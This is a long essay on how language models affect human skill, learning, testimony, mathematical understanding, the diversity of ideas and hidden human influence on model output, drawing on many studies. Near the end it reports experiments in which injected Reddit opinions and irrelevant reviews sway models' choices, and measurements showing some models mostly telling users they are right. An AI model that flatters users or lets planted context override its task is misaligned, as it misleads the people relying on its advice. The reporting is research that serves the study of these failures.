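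### Losing a skill already held

The best-known evidence on people who are already skilled comes from medicine. Cash and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and others of doctors who use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before their hospitals introduced an AI tool for detecting adenomas, the doctors found them in about 28.4% of patients. In the following three months, the tool was available for only some examinations. When the doctors worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients.

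A fall of six percentage points could mean that many patients left with growths that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. But the study was observational and looked back at two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have affected the result. For example, the later patients could have been younger, with fewer adenomas to find, or the hospitals could have been busier.

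Cash and colleagues report that examinations were randomly assigned to have the tool or not. This helps show whether doctors find more adenomas with the tool than without it in the same months. But the evidence for lost skill comes from comparing examinations before and after the tool was introduced, and patients were not randomly assigned to those periods. Records from similar hospitals that never introduced the tool would help, because a fall in adenoma detection there over the same months would point to another cause.

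Even if the tool caused the fall, the doctors may still be able to recognise adenomas. They may have got used to software pointing out growths and look less carefully when it is off, in which case they might recover after a week without it. If they have lost the skill, they would need retraining. Cash and colleagues say only that the tool "may have led to skill decay", and they list refresher training among the questions that still need research.

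The tool also detects growths rather than writing text, so the study is at best an analogy for the effect of drafting letters with a language model for two years. Writing a letter uses several skills, and a manager who still edits carefully would keep practising some of them. Levy plausibly suspects that practised writers lose less than beginners, but Cash and colleagues treat the effect of prior skill as an open question.

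People can also easily mistake the end of a benefit for a loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin cite two studies in which AI improved people's office writing and data science work, but the improvement disappeared when they worked alone again. One of these studies compares AI to an "exoskeleton", a powered frame that strengthens its wearer. Someone who takes off an exoskeleton is no weaker than before they put it on. Similarly, an employer who hoped staff would learn data science this way would be disappointed, but the staff would be no less skilled than before.

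Aviation offers a precedent for taking precautions before the evidence is complete. As Bastani and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly when it failed. An office could similarly have staff write some letters without a model.

### Attention, memory and reasoning

Much of the publicity for the broader idea that AI damages the mind came from an experiment at the MIT Media Lab. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, eighteen used a search engine, and eighteen used no tools. Electrodes on their scalps recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers then calculated "connectivity", a measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes were statistically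 related.

"Your Brain on ChatGPT" reported that brain connectivity was strongest in people who wrote essays without tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and were worse at quoting from them a few minutes later. The paper called the drawbacks of this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

These measurements mainly describe what people did while ChatGPT was helping them. Doing less work with help doesn't mean they lost the ability to do it alone. The quoting result has a similar explanation. If someone had asked Nora to repeat the line about patience an hour after the funeral, she might have struggled, even with a good memory, because she had never chosen its words.

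Testing whether an ability has declined requires taking the tool away. Kosmyna and colleagues did this in a fourth session, for which only 18 of the 54 participants returned. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and those who had worked without tools now used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity, which the researchers took as a sign that the earlier effects had lingered. But these participants were writing without tools for the first time in the experiment, while the group that began without tools had already done so three times, so practice alone could have produced a difference between them.

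In a comment on the MIT study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the project and its dataset but raise many objections. They calculate that this kind of design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also point out that participants in the fourth session wrote about topics they had seen before, and recommend adding a comparison group that returns to a familiar topic with the same tool as before.

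Several of Stanković and colleagues' objections concern the EEG analysis. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. With the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about fifty "significant" results even if the groups did not differ. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues find the description too vague to check. They add that a "significant connection" in the study means one that was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of such connections doesn't measure how active a group's brains were overall. The pattern was also less consistent than the headline result suggests, since the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the group without tools in one frequency band.

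The memory results have problems too. The paper contradicts itself on whether former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately in the fourth session than people who had just switched to ChatGPT. In the earlier sessions, people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people remember less the more help they get. Stanković and colleagues would rather know whether participants understood their own arguments. The researchers asked participants about this but did not report the answers.

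Kosmyna and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they acknowledge that the sample was small and came from a few neighbouring institutions, and that the results may not apply to other tasks. The experiment provides some evidence that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT helps to write it, but very little evidence that their general abilities decline.

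General abilities may also be harder to damage than skills. Cash and colleagues point to research on brain training, in which people practise tasks meant to improve memory or attention. They get better at those tasks, but the improvement rarely carries over to other tasks. If working memory changes so little after months of practice, a few months of delegating to a model may not do it much harm.

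This argument is reassuring but not decisive, because an ability that is hard to raise could still be easy to lower. Cash and colleagues also note that schooling seems to modestly change basic abilities. School lasts for years and begins in childhood, so short experiments with adults can't rule out an effect on children who grow up with chatbots.

Habits might change before abilities do. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, suggests a possible "cognitive debt cycle" in which students delegate a task, become worse at doing it alone, and so have more reason to delegate it next time. Students further along in their studies, or with more experience of AI, did not automatically use it more responsibly. The cycle is a hypothesis about where the students' habits could lead, and testing it would require measuring the same students' unaided work over several years.

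### When a model helps people learn

Some studies have found that people learn well with AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, and no help in an experiment with 274 people across four areas of mathematics. People who received ChatGPT's help had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Their gains were also larger than those from the human tutors' help, but that difference could have been chance. A study of this size could miss a real difference in either direction, so "equivalent" in the title is a little strong.

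This result is compatible with the harm that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey, because the two studies compared AI with different things. The Turkish pupils without AI had textbooks and their notes while they worked on a problem, whereas the people without help in the ChatGPT experiment had only the problems. A written explanation can be better than no help and still be worse than working through the same problem with a textbook.

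*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports on AI mentoring for pupils from poorer families. The mentor was not allowed to give answers. It asked pupils about their strategies and had them reflect on their progress. The study found that this could help them manage their own learning. Cash and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that people perform better later, even without AI, after using it for feedback or studying its output as an example to imitate.

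The choice of model seems to matter less than one might expect. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference in results between ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4, between subjects, or between shorter and longer courses. The analysis could have missed real differences, but its findings fit the evidence from Turkey, where the same model had different effects depending on the instructions it was given.

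What the learner does seems to matter more, including whether she tries a problem before asking for help. A pupil who tries first finds out where she gets stuck. If she starts by asking for the answer, she may never learn that she would have mistakenly added the denominators. The programmers who worked without AI probably benefited from their errors in this way.

People can learn from a finished answer without first attempting the problem themselves, if they study how the answer works. The two programmers with the highest average score in Shen and Tamkin's table had the assistant write the code before they asked about it. Two people are too few to prove much, but textbooks have long taught with worked examples, and Cash and colleagues' evidence on imitation also supports this.

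Another difference is whether the model gives hints or answers. If a pupil is stuck on 5/6 − 1/3 and the model suggests writing both fractions in sixths, she still has to work out that 1/3 is 2/6, subtract, and simplify 3/6 to 1/2. If it gives her 1/2, she has nothing left to practise. GPT Tutor gave hints of this kind, and pupils who used it avoided the loss that GPT Base caused. The trial can't show that the hints alone made the difference, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not raise exam scores above those of pupils with textbooks.

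The same trial shows why it matters to test people without the model. If Bastani and colleagues had marked only the practice problems, they would have reported that GPT Base improved pupils' mathematics by 48%. Teachers who judge learning by homework can make this mistake, because a pupil's homework may improve while she learns less.

Comparing a student's AI-assisted homework with her unaided exam also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found a large gap between the two in a pilot study, but notes that exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes. Many students did worse in exams than in homework long before chatbots existed. The trials avoid this problem by giving the same unaided test to people who learned with AI and people who learned without it.

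Such a test only works if nobody cheats. In two early pilots, Shen and Tamkin found that about 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after the researchers made the rules more explicit. They switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings before running the main experiment. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use AI or other outside help. Cheating on the final problems would make the harm from AI look larger than it was if the group without the assistant cheated more, and smaller if the people who had just lost their assistant cheated more.

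The Turkish pupils had less opportunity to cheat, because a teacher and another member of staff were in the room to stop them using other websites or programs. This supervision may also have helped GPT Tutor work. At home, a pupil who is tired of hints can open another chatbot and ask it for the answer. Most users of the assistant in Liu's second experiment asked for answers when they were free to choose.

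## What readers and research communities learn from generated text

A pupil who gets the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 from a chatbot may learn nothing about fractions, but she can still text "1/2" to a classmate, who then has a true result. If he checks it on a calculator, he has a justified belief. If he can also see why it is right, he understands the result and can probably solve the next problem himself.

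The charge that language models stop people gaining new knowledge depends on whether "knowledge" includes understanding. Knowing something takes some justification, which a lucky guess lacks, but it doesn't take understanding. Most people know that aspirin relieves headaches but couldn't say how. Someone can therefore gain knowledge from generated text if they have a good reason to believe it. Understanding is harder to pass on, because the reader has to work some of it out.

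### Taking someone's word

Nobody can check most of what they read, so a reader's reason for believing something is often that a particular person said it. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that generated text can't supply it. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People have to rely on each other for claims that they can't easily check.
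2. They can do this because a speaker stakes some reputation on a claim, answers questions about it, and corrects it if it turns out to be wrong.
3. Nobody behind a generated text does these things.
4. So generated text is not testimony, and people shouldn't share it as if someone had written it.

One of the essay's examples shows why the source matters. David thinks his group should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, Alice has only one accuser, not two, and David can question Eve, but he would have nobody to question if they had both pasted in text from a chatbot.

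The essay also argues that people who share generated text containing something surprising don't know enough to post it if they haven't investigated, and could write something better themselves if they have. The second claim is too strong, because Fourie's slow writer of English might investigate thoroughly and still write a worse account than the model.

Commenters disputed the third premise. One wrote that interacting with a model seems to contradict the claim that no thought process is behind its words. On this view, a reader who doubts a generated claim can question the model, as David could question Eve. The essay's author replied that models may have the mental states needed for grammar and simple facts, but lack the deeper ones that produce new concepts.

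Questioning a model works well when the reader can check its replies. A reader who asks why a step in a proof holds can follow the model's derivation without trusting the model. Questioning wouldn't help the theatre's director, because the model has no information about the foundation's decision. According to the essay, even if models turn out to have minds, their text is still not the testimony of the person who shares it. That seems right, and it is enough to condemn the grant letter, which the theatre read as the manager's word.

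But a source can justify a belief without giving testimony. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no reputation to lose, because they know that thermometers are usually right. Readers could treat a model in the same way on subjects where it has a good record. The argument therefore shows that generated text is a different kind of evidence from testimony, and that readers have to assess it differently.

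Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, worries that accountability for such text spreads out among the people who wrote the prompt, trained the model and produced the data. He proposes measuring readers' doubt about who wrote a text as "authorship entropy". If P(a) is the probability that a given candidate wrote it, then

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

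A reader who thinks that the manager and a model are equally likely to have written the letter has one bit of authorship entropy. If the foundation tells her that a model wrote it, the entropy falls to zero. She still has nobody to question about the letter, because authorship entropy measures only uncertainty about who wrote it, not whether anyone is accountable for it.

Srivastava's other proposal, "proof of interaction", comes closer to addressing the problem. Writing software would keep a secure record that a person had substantially worked on a text or approved it. He accepts that people could fake the edits. In the grant letter case, though, even a simple log might show that the manager had the draft open for only twenty seconds.

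### An expert's name as evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, made a narrower argument in July 2026, which Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes at length. Readers have little time and can't judge every detail outside their own speciality. They need evidence about which arguments deserve attention, and the fact that an expert wrote a text is such evidence. Schwitzgebel thinks this holds even if a model could have produced the same words.

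He doesn't think an expert can supply this evidence by approving a model's draft. Readers easily accept an approximate word once it is on the page. Experts also respond to considerations they couldn't list, so they may not notice that they would have phrased a sentence differently.

Schwitzgebel's argument is only about what to read and how far to trust it. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, and he doesn't ask philosophers to give up language models altogether. He does think that journals should reject AI-written submissions, and several commenters objected to this. Dale Miller argued that publication in a leading journal is already such strong evidence of quality that human authorship may add little. Another commenter replied that published papers vary a great deal, and that the author has usually thought about the subject more than any reviewer. Eli Alshanetsky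 agreed that an expert's choice of words is valuable, but warned that without a public way to verify authorship, journals would have to rely on pledges and hunches.

The argument also assumes that human experts think better than models, which is safer to assume in some subjects than in others. A strong model's name on a proof may now be better evidence that the proof is correct than an unknown mathematician's.

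Readers also want to know whether a text is worth working through, not only whether it is correct. One commenter described struggling with a passage that Claude had written and realising that it might not make sense at all. With a human author, they had usually assumed that a hard passage would be worth the effort. Readers who lose that confidence may give up on difficult texts that they could have learned from.

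Scholars also disagree about what academic publication is for. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* argues that publication exposes researchers to correction by their peers, and that writing their own paragraphs prepares them to respond. It reports the opposing view of Daniel Kodsi, editor of *The Philosophers' Magazine*: "What matters is the research, not the researcher." Kodsi's view works well for a single finding that others can test, but less well when the fault lies in how a researcher works. If a chemist has calibrated her scales wrongly, her colleagues need to correct her as well as the paper, or her later papers will contain the same error.

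### Proof and understanding in mathematics

Mathematicians rely less on trusting the source of a result, because they can check its proof. They can also write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This makes it easier in mathematics than in most subjects to tell whether a model's result is justified, and models now produce justified results for major open problems.

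On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look similar, but only the determinant can be calculated with relatively few additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. If new results count as new knowledge, the claim that using language models prevents new knowledge is false.

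In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that mathematicians want more than results. They discuss OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published a Lean proof and a written one. De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp, discuss and use elsewhere. The two used to come together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding some of the main ideas. A model can now produce a logical proof before any human understands why the theorem is true.

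They conclude that OpenAI produced an answer but not yet a solution. This is partly a disagreement about the word "solve", since most people would say that a correct proof solves a problem. But the distinction is useful, and it applies to human work too, because a field can get stuck for lack of a full proof as well as for lack of the idea behind one. De Toffoli and Duede recall that William Thurston, a celebrated geometer, had a major insight, but his incomplete proofs of it were said to have obstructed other mathematicians.

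Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that models can solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies racing to announce solutions will leave no time for this work, and that ideas will stop passing from one mathematician to another.

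In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) adds a practical reason to care about understanding. Cohn argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to ask, so they can't simply tell mathematicians what they want to know and take the answer away.

Other mathematicians objected to the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that people learn a lot from a problem whether or not they solve it. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which are each 6 apart. He never proved the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he studied them later, at school or university, because he had discovered them himself. Some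 mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. Gowers declined to sign because he doesn't want to tell them, or himself, that this attitude is wrong.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what models produce, as they already do with human work. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, doubts that the profession has treated understanding as its goal, because it has not taken much care of its students and ideas. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, thinks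 that the economics of the field had led people to treat the residue of mathematical work as its product long before language models existed.

These objections weaken the medallists' description of their profession more than they weaken the warning. Nguyen's answer works only if mathematicians do the interpreting, and they have less reason to do it when a computer has already checked the proof.

### Three authors and a model's idea

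*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) shows what this interpreting can look like. It gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. For example, if cables between three towns would cost £3 million, £4 million and £6 million, the two cheapest connect all three towns for £7 million. With millions of possible cables, a computer needs a fast method to find the cheapest set. The running time of the paper's method grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables. An earlier method was about as fast but relied on random choices, and researchers had spent decades looking for one that didn't.

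Aaronson reports that the three authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra produced the ideas, and the authors verified, simplified and clarified them. Verifying the ideas gave other researchers better reason to believe the result, and simplifying and clarifying them made it easier to understand. This is much of the work that the medallists fear nobody will do. But the problem was famous, and three experts were willing to spend time on it, which they might not do for a thousand minor results. Gowers's experience with cubes also suggests that people may understand less from tidying up an idea than from finding it, although this is only one man's recollection.

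Khanna, Putterman and Song are the paper's only named authors, although they say they did not come up with its main ideas. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cited their paper within the month, is also by human authors. It states in an acknowledgement that two OpenAI models helped with some of the proofs and the writing.

Mathematicians and companies disagree about whether this is the right way to give credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for humans. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

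Listing Claude as an author tells readers where the ideas came from, but nobody can hold Claude responsible for an error. A company can take responsibility, but only a person or a model can answer a reader's question about the proof. Human authors can take responsibility and answer questions if they have checked the work properly, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did. But their names alone would mislead readers about who thought of the method, so the statement about the model matters as much as the list of authors.

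Credit becomes harder to assign when several people use the same model. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in California used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways on one problem in the summer of 2026. People normally call it independent discovery when two teams prove the same thing separately, but these teams had consulted the same source. The shared source matters little for whether the proofs are correct, because anyone can check them. It matters more for advice that nobody can easily check, such as when two friends recommend the same career move and may have asked the same chatbot.

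### Whether ideas become more alike

If millions of people consult a few models, their ideas may also become more alike. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, tries to explain how, beginning with each person's decision to defer. A person accepts the model's text when

P(AI) × B − C(AI) > P(self) × B − C(self)

B is the benefit of a good result, P is the person's estimate of the chance that a method will produce one, and C is the effort it takes. Suppose a manager thinks a good letter is worth an hour of her time. She thinks she has a 90% chance of writing one in 30 minutes, and that the model has an 80% chance of producing one with three minutes of her time. Using the model is worth 0.8 × 60 − 3 = 45 minutes to her, and writing the letter herself is worth 0.9 × 60 − 30 = 24. She uses the model even though she thinks it is less likely to produce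 a good letter. The choice is sensible for her, but if every foundation makes the same choice, the letters will come from very few sources.

Ghafouri calls the technical side of the process the "AI Prism". He says that the first stage of training pulls a model towards the average of its data, post-training favours answers that raters like, a low temperature removes the less likely wordings, and a few companies deliver the results to everyone. The claim about the first stage is doubtful as he states it, because a model that predicts well has to give rare continuations their proper probability. But *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the sameness of models' output to base models, which counts in his favour. Researchers still debate how alike the outputs are, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the case for sameness in open-ended tasks.

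Ghafouri also expects the opposite effect under some conditions. Specialists often can't use each other's ideas because they don't share a vocabulary, and a model can put those ideas into common language. In one of his examples, a city planner has a model explain research on fungal networks as if it were describing a transit system, and learns about backup routes. He thinks such borrowing produces something new only if the model translates well, saves the user effort, and leaves the user to judge the result. He multiplies these three factors, so the gain is zero without the user's judgement.

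Whether variety rises or falls then depends on what people use models for. Ghafouri expects it to fall when a model does what its user could already do, such as routine legal drafting. He expects it to rise when the model adds something an expert lacks, such as a way into a distant field. Suppose each use of the second kind adds three units of variety and each routine use removes one. Variety would grow only if more than a quarter of uses were of the second kind. Employers can affect that share. A consulting firm that pays its analysts for speed will get similar reports. A firm may avoid this if it uses a model to criticise each plan before it is final and rewards surprising conclusions.

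Ghafouri measures these losses by how alike texts in one field become, and the gains by new links between fields. The theory has no way to convert one into the other, so nobody can calculate the net effect.

Parts of the theory are easier to test. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, had native and non-native speakers of English write metaphors. Some worked without AI. Others thought of a metaphor themselves and then got AI suggestions for the short explanation that went with it. A third group got AI suggestions for the metaphor as well. The researchers then used a program that represents meanings as numbers to measure how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on its topic. Higher scores mean that the metaphors were more alike:

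| How people wrote | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Own metaphor, AI help with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggestions for the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |

The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied ideas, but hardly at all when it helped only with the explanation. This supports Ghafouri's view that the effect depends on how people use the model, and fits Fourie's distinction between delegating sentences and delegating the first statement of a problem. But when Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, the responses within each AI-assisted group were more alike than those in the group without AI. Help with the wording therefore made people express their ideas in more similar ways, even though the ideas stayed varied.

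Dong and Yakura also asked three models to write as the participants, and gave the models each person's age, education, first language and other details. Every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set. Raising the temperature made the metaphors more varied, up to a point, but at the highest setting about one in seven of one model's words was gibberish.

The experiment didn't test Ghafouri's more hopeful prediction, because nobody had to combine ideas from distant fields. He cites some evidence for it, including a study in which stories lost originality when passed along a chain of AI systems but gained it when the chain mixed people and AI.

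People may still choose the kind of help that reduces variety. Dong and Yakura had 351 other people rate the metaphors without knowing which ones AI had helped with. Writers generally got higher ratings when AI had suggested the metaphor, so a writer who wanted to impress readers had good reason to ask AI for one.

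## Agency smuggling: the human choices behind a model's output

Readers who admire a metaphor usually credit its author, but if a model suggested it, some of the credit belongs elsewhere. Agency smuggling is the charge that human choices entered a text without acknowledgement, and it can mean two quite different things.

The *missing-people* charge applies when an account makes a model seem to have acted alone by leaving out the people who supplied its goals. A headline such as "AI rejects 4,000 job applicants" leaves out the employer who bought the system and set the criteria. The *hidden-slant* charge applies when designers' choices reach users unnoticed through the model's text and are mistaken for the user's own view or a neutral answer. A shy applicant could fairly make this charge if a model polished her covering letter and made her sound brash.

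### When a model seems to act alone

*AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that describing AI systems as independent agents only draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use them. The paper says that to act, a system would need its own intention, an inner picture of the situation, a real alternative and a moment of conscious decision. It adds that AI systems get their goals from outside, and that when they fail, manufacturers and operators adjust them as they would any other tool.

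Air Canada tried something like this when it argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot on its website had told a customer, Jake Moffatt. The chatbot had wrongly said that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument because the chatbot was part of its website, and ordered the airline to pay.

People also leave the humans out when they have no motive like Air Canada's. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, point out that people tend to picture large social systems as characters because the systems are hard to think about. People talk about what "the market" wants, and they have always passed on information through invented figures such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit. A chatbot is even easier to picture as a character because it writes "I".

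The charge can hold even if models have agency. A shop assistant who cheats a customer is an agent, but the customer can still complain to the shop. So even someone who thinks a model makes its own decisions should want to know who trained it, who gave it the job and who could have stopped it.

### What designers, users and earlier writers contribute

There is a strong case that developers put their purposes into a model's output. They choose the examples for post-training, write the guidelines that raters follow, and decide what the model should refuse. They, or a business that offers the model to its customers, can also add standing instructions, which the program places before every conversation and users don't normally see. A developer that trains its model never to recommend a particular share has made that choice deliberately, for everyone who asks, and can later reverse it.

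But developers foresee very few of the resulting sentences, and may not foresee the general tendency either. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave three families of models questions from a large survey of American voters, before and after post-training. They placed the answers on a scale from −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican). On the 2022 questions, post-training moved the answers left by 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama, and all three ended up close to the average strong Democrat. The two versions of each model shared the same first stage of training, so the shift must have come from what developers did afterwards.

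Qwen comes from a Chinese company, Falcon from an institute in Abu Dhabi and Llama from an American company. Their models' lean towards the Democratic Party probably arose because the developers rewarded answers that seemed considerate and reasonable to their raters. It is unlikely that all three set out to support the party. Similarly, the architects of a curved glass tower in London chose its shape but did not intend the heat from its reflected sunlight, which melted parts of a parked Jaguar in 2013.

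Users supply the purpose of each text, and they can supply much more. *Distant Writing* (Floridi, 2025) describes authors who work as designers. They give a model precise instructions for a story, judge the result and refine it. A novelist might specify the characters, the order of events and what the narrator fails to notice, and then reject nine drafts of a chapter. She has made most of the choices her readers care about, even if she typed none of the sentences. Nora did this on a smaller scale when she outlined her father's eulogy. The foundation manager asked only for a polite refusal, which left open the reason, the length and whether to invite the applicant to reapply. Short prompts settle few of the choices in a text, and the amount they settle can be measured in bits.

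The people who wrote the training text supplied nearly everything else, including the conventions of refusal letters and eulogies. Farrell and colleagues argue that a large model is best understood as a "cultural and social technology" that, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, lets people use information that others have gathered. In their example, someone who asks a bot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers.

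Markets are the most helpful comparison. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know and want, and a shopper can use it without understanding any of that. But the price of bread isn't anybody's opinion about what bread should cost. Similarly, thousands of applicants shaped a model's typical covering letter, each trying to get a different job, and none of them intended anything for the person who now asks for help. The view of models as cultural technologies therefore explains where the material came from much better than it explains who meant it.

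### Changing one thing at a time

A fairly simple way to compare these influences in a particular case is to change what one party chose, keep everything else the same, and see what happens to the output. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the comparison needs many replies to each version.

Amir rents a flat in Leeds and asks a chatbot, "Should I rent or buy?" Suppose that someone sends the question in 100 separate conversations and 70 replies recommend buying. The other figures in this table are also invented:

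| What changes | Replies that recommend buying |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
| The developer instructs the model to compare costs before giving advice | 45 |
| Amir adds that he may move abroad in two years | 10 |
| The training text includes far more from Switzerland, where most households rent | 50 |

Amir's extra sentence makes a difference of 60 points, the developer's instruction 25 and the change of training text 20. These effects add up to 105, but there were only 70 recommendations to explain, so they are not shares of a whole. They also depend on each other, and other people's choices have more influence when Amir leaves more out. If he has already mentioned the move, the developer's instruction might leave the figure at 10, so its effect would shrink from 25 points to zero.

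The result also depends on what the new choice is. A developer who ordered the model always to recommend renting could bring the figure down to zero, making developers look far more powerful than they do in the table. A party may also have contributed to the advice even if changing its choice has no effect. If the training text and the raters both favoured buying, either might be enough to produce the advice, so removing one would not change it.

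Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model on different text, but they can add a text to its prompt, much as a search tool does. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, did this with five models and a set of choices about housing. Before each choice, the model received a real Reddit opinion that gave someone's experiences and reasons but no facts about the case. Swapping that opinion for an opposing one changed the probability of choosing a given option by about 56 percentage points. The change was 40 points for choices about energy and 28 for choices about working arrangements. Reminding the models to be objective reduced these changes by only 15% to 20%.

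So if Amir's chatbot searches the web, a comment from a stranger who regrets buying a house may have a large effect on the advice Amir gets. The experiment doesn't measure the influence of one comment among trillions of words of training text, but that influence is presumably tiny.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows why influence isn't the same as agency. The models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so each task had one correct answer. They then added reviews of features that weren't on the list, such as packaging. The probability of choosing a wrong product rose by 19 percentage points when a review praised it, and by 17 when a review criticised it. A reviewer who tried to warn people off a kettle would therefore have made the model more likely to choose it. The test would correctly record the reviewer's influence on the output, but it would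 be absurd to say that the output carried out the reviewer's wishes.

### Advice that leans

It is much easier to vary the user's side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, took 220 questions without a correct answer, on subjects from public policy to etiquette, and made six models pick a side on each. In new conversations, they then asked for help in thinking the question through, sometimes as a user who leaned towards the model's side and sometimes as one who leaned the other way. Two further models scored the replies from +4 (entirely for the side the model had picked) to −4 (entirely against it). If s₁ is the score when the user agrees with the model and s₂ the score when the user disagrees, then

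model's influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

user's influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

A model that always takes the user's side scores +4 and −4, which makes its own influence 0 and the user's 4. One real pair of replies concerned whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Claude Sonnet 5 had picked "acceptable". Its reply scored 1.5 when the user agreed and 2 when the user disagreed, so the model's influence was 1.75 and the user's was −0.25. Both users got advice that mildly favoured asking, and the model presented both replies as a way to test the user's view.

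On the 50 questions about public policy, the averages differed a great deal between models:

| Model | Model's influence | User's influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

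When asked whether governments should cancel student debt, Grok began every reply with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Ministral mostly told users they were right. Claude and Muse usually reached no conclusion, though apparently for different reasons. When the researchers forced a choice, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%. So when a model declines to give a verdict, the user can't tell whether it leans strongly or weakly.

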